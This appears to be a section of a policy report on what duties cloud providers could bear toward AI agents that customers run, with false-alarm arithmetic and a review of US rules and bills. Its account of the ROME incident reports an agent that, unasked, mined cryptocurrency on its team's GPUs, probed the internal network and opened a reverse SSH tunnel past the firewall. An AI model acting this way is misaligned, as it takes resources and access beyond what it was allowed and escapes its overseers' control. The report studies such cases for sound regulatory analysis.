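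Hardware can also provide evidence about the person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a system that ties an agent's key to a device, and notes that the IETF draft ties the key neither to a device nor to a human approver's passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic key on someone's phone or laptop, which they typically unlock with a fingerprint or PIN. If every push in job D required a passkey signature, there would be a record that somebody had unlocked the approver's device at 8:40 a.m. No provider can learn that much from a login or a chat message, but the signature would not show that the approver had read the patch.

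These hardware measures are optional. Kasselman and colleagues recommend protecting keys in hardware where it is available but don't require it. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform offers hardware monitoring as an addition to its software controls, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026).

### Whether customers would tell the truth

One objection to customer declarations is that the people who most need watching won't make them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that agents running on models that attackers host themselves will mostly have no ID. Some honest customers will also fail to declare agents, because a programmer may have set one up and forgotten it, or never told the person who fills in the provider's forms.

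Third-party checks don't necessarily help. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A certificate that is easy to get attracts sites that need to look trustworthy. If providers gave declared agents looser limits, some customers would declare for that reason alone. If declaring an agent brought only paperwork, the shop might classify job E as a build pipeline, which would be partly true.

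Identifying agents honestly can also expose customers to attack. An attacker who obtained a list of agent IDs would know which customers run agents and perhaps which services those agents use, and could plant malicious instructions in those services. Attackers could also steal the IDs themselves. A provider that asks customers to identify their agents therefore has a duty to protect their answers.

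One argument for declarations is that most customers have no obvious reason to lie. The shop runs job C to save its programmers' time, and Cloudways' customers bought a product with "AI Agents" in its name. Nobody knows how many such customers there are, but they include many whose agents a provider would otherwise struggle to find, such as those who run a home-made loop through a private relay. They also include the owners of many cron jobs and pipelines, who could truthfully answer "no" so that the provider would not have to classify their work.

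A false answer can itself violate the provider's terms or a law. In that case, the provider has to prove only that the answer was false, and can do so after an incident. If job C deleted the order database, investigators with access to the machine could read its code and logs, find the loop and compare it with what the shop had declared. They would not need a detector able to pick out job C beforehand from thousands of similar workloads. The threat of enforcement would deter a business with a name and a payment card on file more than someone who had signed up with false details.

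A provider could also use declarations to decide when to ask questions, much as Heim and colleagues proposed for AI training. If a customer has declared that it runs no agents but its machine calls a model API all night, the provider has reason to ask why. The owner of job F could reply that a fixed script makes all those calls, and its declaration would still be true.

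## Drafting a provider duty and counting its errors

Any duty on hosting providers would rest on evidence that is sometimes wrong. How much these errors matter depends on how rare agents are and on what the law requires a provider to do to a customer it suspects.

### False alarms when agents are rare

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000,000 workloads, of which 20,000 (2%) are agents. Its test catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary workloads, such as cron jobs and build pipelines (a false-positive rate of 1%). The test therefore flags 18,000 agents and 9,800 of the 980,000 ordinary workloads. Its precision, the share of flagged workloads that are agents, is 18,000 out of 27,800, or about 65%.

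If only 0.2% of the workloads are agents, the same test flags 1,800 agents and 9,980 ordinary workloads, and its precision falls to about 15%. Its error rates are the same, but there are fewer agents to find and about as many ordinary workloads to mistake for them.

If p is the share of workloads that are agents, r the share of agents that the test catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

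When p is small, improving r barely raises precision. At p = 0.2%, a test that caught every agent would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 64%. To reach 90% precision, the provider would need a test that wrongly flagged only about one ordinary workload in 5,000.

Both shares of agents are illustrative. The real share would depend partly on what the law counted as a workload, since agents would presumably be much rarer among runs of serverless functions than among virtual machines rented by software companies. The 1% is also an assumption, and perhaps an optimistic one, since even Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for AI training, which used a far more distinctive signal, exceeded 3%.

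A provider would also run its test more than once. If it tested every night and the errors were independent, it would flag about 26% of its ordinary workloads, or some 255,000, at least once in 30 nights. Real errors would probably repeat, because a job that installs packages in a shell looks the same every night. The number of workloads flagged at least once would then grow more slowly, but the provider would contact the same innocent customers every morning.

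### What nine clean tests establish

In Canale and Soulis's laptop experiment, Agent Detector flagged none of nine ordinary workloads. Nine workloads are too few to show that its false-positive rate is near zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false positives in nine workloads is (1 − f)⁹, so a detector with a 10% rate would flag none of them 39% of the time.

With no false flags among the nine ordinary workloads, the usual 95% interval for the false-flag rate has an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/9), or about 34%. Any higher rate would produce a result with no false flags less than 2.5% of the time. At the 34% rate, the provider with 20,000 agents would flag roughly 330,000 ordinary workloads, and about one flag in twenty would be correct. The researchers had also used one of the nine workloads to correct the program, and excluding it raises the limit to 37%.

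The 34% is the highest rate the experiment can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. It also depends on the nine workloads being a random sample, which they were not, because the researchers built three of them to be as confusing as possible. The rate among a provider's own customers could be lower or higher. Canale and Soulis expect build farms, data-science notebooks and pipelines that call language models to show patterns that never appeared on their laptop.

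A provider would need about 370 clean results from randomly chosen ordinary workloads to show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, and more than 18,000 to show that it is below one in 5,000. Canale and Soulis propose a field study in which their detector would run silently on a pilot group for a few weeks and report only totals. A legislature could require a similar study of cloud detectors before any duty took effect. Most of the work would be finding out which flagged workloads really were agents, because somebody would have to ask the customers or read their code.

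### How a US proposal defined a reportable workload

The US Commerce Department has already tried to make cloud companies report one kind of workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

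The definition described training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data" using computing power, which would include training even a small autoscaler that learns when to rent machines. But the model also had to be large and have capabilities that could aid malicious activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Commerce left the technical conditions for such a model to later rules, which it could update as the technology changed, and suggested they might include a threshold for the computation used in training.

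The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out the resulting uncertainty in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), noting that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models. But a computation threshold would at least have given providers something to check against their billing records. A drafter who copied this structure for agents would have no similar quantity to put in the later rules, because the natural choice would be the number of times a model's output selects the next action, which a provider normally can't observe.

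A provider would have had to report within 15 days of a covered transaction or of gaining "knowledge" of one. Commerce defined knowledge to include reason to know and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Deliberately avoiding the facts could count as evidence of that awareness. The report would have given the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated amount of computation, the dates of the training run and the type of chip. Providers would also have had to describe to Commerce the tools they used to detect such runs.

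The proposal used examples to address arrangements split among companies. In one, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report, not the building's owner. A rule for agents could similarly assign the duty to whoever runs the loop. This would suit Cursor's arrangement but leave a gap when the loop runs on the customer's own laptop.

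In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but considered the proposed methods ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier version of the proposal thought that skilled attackers would get around the identity checks.

The proposal has not become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed and not enacted, though the entry's summary relies on a copy from March 2025. The legal basis for the proposal's two parts now differs. According to a March 2026 White House notice, a January 2025 order revoked the executive order behind the AI-training reports. The same notice continued the national emergency on which the customer-identification order depends. A July 2026 summary of Commerce's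 regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg doesn't list the proposal among either the coming or the withdrawn rules, but the summary is selective, so Commerce may still have plans for it.

### Laws and bills on the hosts of agents in 2026

A general search for US laws and bills found none that gives hosting providers duties regarding the agents their customers run. The search did not cover EU or Chinese law. A selective tracker of federal AI legislation from the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated in August, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. A companion tracker from Steptoe (2026) lists its enacted state laws under the heading of developers and deployers.

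The AI AGENT Act, the Senate bill on shopping and similar agents, comes closest in subject. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says that such agents and the companies that operate or offer them would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before acting for anyone. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that users could not waive the agents' duties on data use, privacy and security. Large online platforms would have to give registered agents access.

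A company that only rents out the machine has no role in this scheme. A business that installs ready-made agents for its customers might count as offering them, but only if those agents dealt with large platforms on a user's behalf. The bill also has a different purpose, which Senator Warner's office (2026) describes as opening digital markets to competition, so it would help agents reach more services.

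Recent US measures that concern cloud companies address access to chips. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim rule on renting advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule adds export controls on certain activities of foreign data centres. Job C, which calls a remote model from an ordinary machine, uses no such chips itself.

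The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill's sponsors want to stop foreign adversaries from renting chips they are barred from buying. But the reporting channel would cover misuse whatever software the customer runs, so it is closer to something providers could use for agents than anything in the AI AGENT Act.

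### Five drafts applied to the nightly jobs

There is no statute to examine, so the drafting choices are easiest to compare using the shop's four nightly jobs. The table shows what five possible duties would mean for each job.

| Duty on the provider | Job A: fixed rules | Job B: one model call | Job C: agent | Job D: agent, a person approves pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and report every unattended agent | outside the duty, but a likely false alarm | outside the duty, but a likely false alarm | reported if the test catches it | depends on the definition of "unattended" |
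| Act on actual knowledge | nothing | nothing | nothing until the provider learns of it | nothing until the provider learns of it |
| Collect customers' declarations | "no agent" | "no agent" | "agent, no approval" | "agent, pushes approved" |
| Regulate products sold for running agents | covered only on such a product | covered only on such a product | covered only on such a product | covered only on such a product |
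| Act on harmful effects | covered if it causes one | covered if it causes one | covered if it causes one | covered if it causes one |

### Detecting and reporting every agent

A duty to find and report all unattended agents would give every provider the same problem as the one with 1,000,000 workloads. If 2% of that provider's workloads are agents, it has 27,800 flags to check. At fifteen minutes each, this would take 6,950 hours, or about four people's work for a year. The owners of the 9,800 ordinary workloads flagged by mistake would also have to explain their workloads.

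A fine for missed agents would make this worse. A provider that could be fined for failing to report job C, but not for reporting job A, would set its test to flag more of both. It would also report job D, because it can't see whether a programmer approves the pushes.

A customer who wanted to avoid a report could send model calls through a private relay, run the loop on a laptop, or rent a confidential virtual machine. If human approval exempted a job from the duty, the customer could also have a programmer press "yes" each morning without reading anything. None of these steps is difficult, and some companies already take them for other reasons.

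Only this draft could find an agent that nobody has declared and that has not yet done anything visibly wrong. Chan and colleagues argued for visibility partly because it gives this kind of early warning. A regulator that waits for a complaint or a harmful effect acts late. This would be a serious argument for the draft if its false-positive rate had been measured at one in 5,000, but no published test has measured that rate for agents among ordinary cloud workloads.

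### Acting on actual knowledge

A narrower law would impose no duty on the provider until it knew about an agent. The provider might learn about job C from a support ticket, a victim's complaint or the police. The burden would be small, and owners of ordinary scripts would seldom notice the law.

Knowing that job C is an agent gives the provider no reason to act, because running an agent is lawful and usually harmless. The duty therefore has to depend on the provider knowing something more, such as that the agent is breaking into another company's network. The word "agent" then adds very little, because a provider that knew a cron job was doing the same thing ought to stop it too.

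The drafter must also decide how much the provider needs to know. Under a definition like Commerce's, a detector's flag might amount to awareness of a high probability. If 2% of workloads are agents, a flag from the test is right 65% of the time, which a court might consider high. If 0.2% are, it is right 15% of the time, which is not high by any ordinary reading. A provider that doesn't know what share of its workloads are agents can't tell how likely a flag is to be right.

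Limiting the duty to actual knowledge avoids this difficulty but rewards providers for not looking, because one that ran no detector and asked no questions would have the fewest obligations. Customers might respond by leaving the word "agent" out of their support tickets, and providers would not learn of forgotten agents unless the agents caused trouble. Still, this draft would make a provider least likely to act against the wrong customer, which matters a lot while detection is poor.

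### Asking every customer

If providers had a duty to collect declarations, every customer would have to answer one question, and the provider would have to store the replies securely. The customer, who knows what the job does, would be responsible for the answer.

A list of agents based on customers' declarations also becomes less accurate as agents become rarer. Suppose that 80% of customers with agents declare them and that one ordinary workload in a thousand is declared an agent by mistake. If 2% of a million workloads are agents, the provider receives 16,000 correct declarations and 980 mistaken ones, so 94% of its list is right. If 0.2% are agents, only 62% is right. These rates, like the shares of agents, are invented, but mistaken declarations are a real possibility when vendors sell fixed scripts as agents, so the wording of the question matters.

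A single answer at sign-up would soon be out of date if the customer had no duty to update it. A cloud law could adapt a rule from Commerce's proposal, which treated certain statements about compliance as continuing in effect until the person who made them notified the department of a change. The proposal also prohibited false statements. If a cloud law did the same, the shop's "no agent" answer would become false on the night the shop replaced job A with job C, and the shop would have to correct it.

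Owners who lie or forget escape this draft, and some would call their agent a pipeline step to avoid the paperwork. The draft is still attractive because nobody has to inspect a customer's machine unless something goes wrong.

### Regulating products sold for running agents

Some companies sell hosted agents, so they already know those workloads are agents. A duty limited to these services would cover Anthropic's Managed Agents, Cursor's cloud agents, Google's Agent Runtime and probably Cloudways' ready-made installations. It would cover Job C if the shop ran it on one of them, but not if it ran on a plain virtual machine.

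These companies don't all have the same powers, so the duty would have to depend on what each one controls. A requirement to keep session logs would be simple for Anthropic and Cursor, which run the agent loop, but might force Cloudways to redesign its product.

There would be a few errors. A rule that treated everything on an agent product as an agent would wrongly include job A if the shop ran it on a Cloudways installation. A better rule would apply only while the product's loop was running.

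The draft's main weakness is that people can avoid it. Customers can run home-made agents on plain virtual machines, and a vendor can rename its product "automation hosting". Commerce defined a cloud service as one where the customer can run "software that is not predefined", and nearly everything that escapes the product draft would run on such a service. If the people who build their own agents are running the ones that most need watching, the law would mostly regulate the easiest cases. In the draft's favor, the regulated companies could start complying without any new method of detection, and many customers will pay for convenience even if it comes with a log.

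### Acting on effects, and the ROME incident

The remaining draft applies to all workloads, not only agents. It would require a provider to act when a workload scans other networks, mines cryptocurrency without authorisation or acquires machines abnormally fast. None of the four jobs would trigger this duty on a normal night.

An incident at Alibaba shows how this can work. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work as an agent. During training, ROME attempted tasks in a closed-off environment where it could call tools and run code. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

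The team assumed it had an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself, although nobody had asked it to and the tasks didn't require it.

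The agent had diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a machine on Alibaba Cloud to an outside address. Because such a tunnel starts inside the network, a firewall that blocks incoming traffic may let it through, and someone outside can then use it to get in. The paper does not list the tunnel among the firewall's alerts, so the researchers may have found it only when they read the logs.

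The firewall therefore flagged the mining traffic and the probing before anyone knew that an agent was the cause. It worked without a definition of an agent and could have produced the same alerts for an intruder's script. The researchers traced the traffic to the agent using the model's logs, which a hosting provider would normally lack. But a provider could have blocked the suspicious connections without knowing what had opened them.

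This is one team's account of its own servers. It is good evidence that an agent can be detected by its effects, but it gives no detection rate. It also doesn't report the number of alerts, how many other alerts from the same firewall were false, or how often the agent misbehaved without triggering one.

An effects rule would miss a lot of harm because it looks like ordinary administration. The coding agent behind the AWS outage caused damage without scanning or mining anything. An agent that sent the shop's customer records to a model company in a prompt would produce an ordinary model call. Since an effect triggers the rule, some damage may occur before the provider responds.

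The rule would also catch legitimate work. Security companies scan networks for their clients, and a shop's autoscaler may rent fifty machines on the morning of a sale. These customers would need a way to register such activity in advance, and the law would need to measure "abnormal" against each customer's own history. Malicious customers would scan slowly or spread their rentals over several accounts. Unlike a private relay, these evasions would limit what they gain, because a slower attack reaches fewer targets and a slower miner earns less.

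False alarms are still possible, and they can outnumber correct alarms when the effect is rare, just as they can when agents are rare. But these alarms are easier to resolve, because an analyst can confirm from connection records that a machine contacted ten thousand addresses in a minute without first deciding whether the program responsible meets a definition of an agent.

### Matching the response to the error

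Whether a provider should act on a flag depends on the response it plans and on how common agents are. If 0.2% of workloads are agents, the test produces about 5.5 false alarms for every agent it finds. Acting on every flag then does more good than harm only if the benefit of acting on a real agent is more than about 5.5 times the harm of acting on an ordinary job. If 2% are agents, the test produces roughly one false alarm for every two agents it finds, so the benefit need only be about half the harm.

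The table applies this to a mistake about job A, the shop's fixed-rule script.

| Response | What the mistake costs the shop | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing connection logs for longer | some privacy | a weak flag |
| Send a notice or a question | a few minutes | a weak flag |
| Report the customer to a regulator | an inquiry, and a record that may outlast the mistake | a flag confirmed by separate evidence |
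| Block one kind of traffic | whatever part of the job needed it | an observed harmful effect |
| Suspend the machine or account | the night's repairs, or the whole online shop | confirmed serious harm |

Canale and Soulis chose the mild end of this range for their detector, which informs users and never blocks. They argue that most people run unapproved agents in good faith and will often change their behaviour once they know the policy. They also expect blocking to push agents to places where the organisation cannot see them. Their reasons concern employees, but a hosting customer can move even more easily, by renting from another company.

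Canale and Soulis warn of fatigue among users who keep seeing a notice about a tool their employer has already approved. To avoid this, a provider could record the shop's answer about job A and ask again only if the job changed substantially.

That answer can also serve as a second test. Suppose the provider asks about every flagged workload, and customers correctly confirm 90% of the agents and wrongly confirm 1% of the ordinary jobs. At an agent share of 0.2%, the 1,800 flagged agents fall to 1,620 and the 9,980 false alarms fall to about 100, which raises precision from 15% to 94%. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A second detector that looked at the same processes and connections would wrongly flag many of the same ordinary programs, whereas the customer has information that no detector has. An owner who wanted to hide an agent would answer "no", so the second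 test would miss it.

Commerce's 2024 proposal had a graded approach as well. Providers that ran an approved anti-abuse programme would be exempt from the identity checks, but not from the AI-training reports. The programme would look for "red flags", and a provider could respond to one by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, suspending the account or telling the police. It could also decide that no response was warranted. A law that required providers to suspend every flagged workload would remove the option of taking no action, which would be the right choice for most of the flags in the 0.2% case.

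Suspension can also cause damage even when the flag is correct. If the provider switches off job C's machine halfway through a change to the order database, the shop may be left with a database that neither the old nor the new code can use. Blocking the harmful connection, or pausing the machine with its memory intact, would be easier to undo. If the provider has to suspend a whole account, the shop needs a person it can reach that night, because a month-long appeal won't help a business that is offline.
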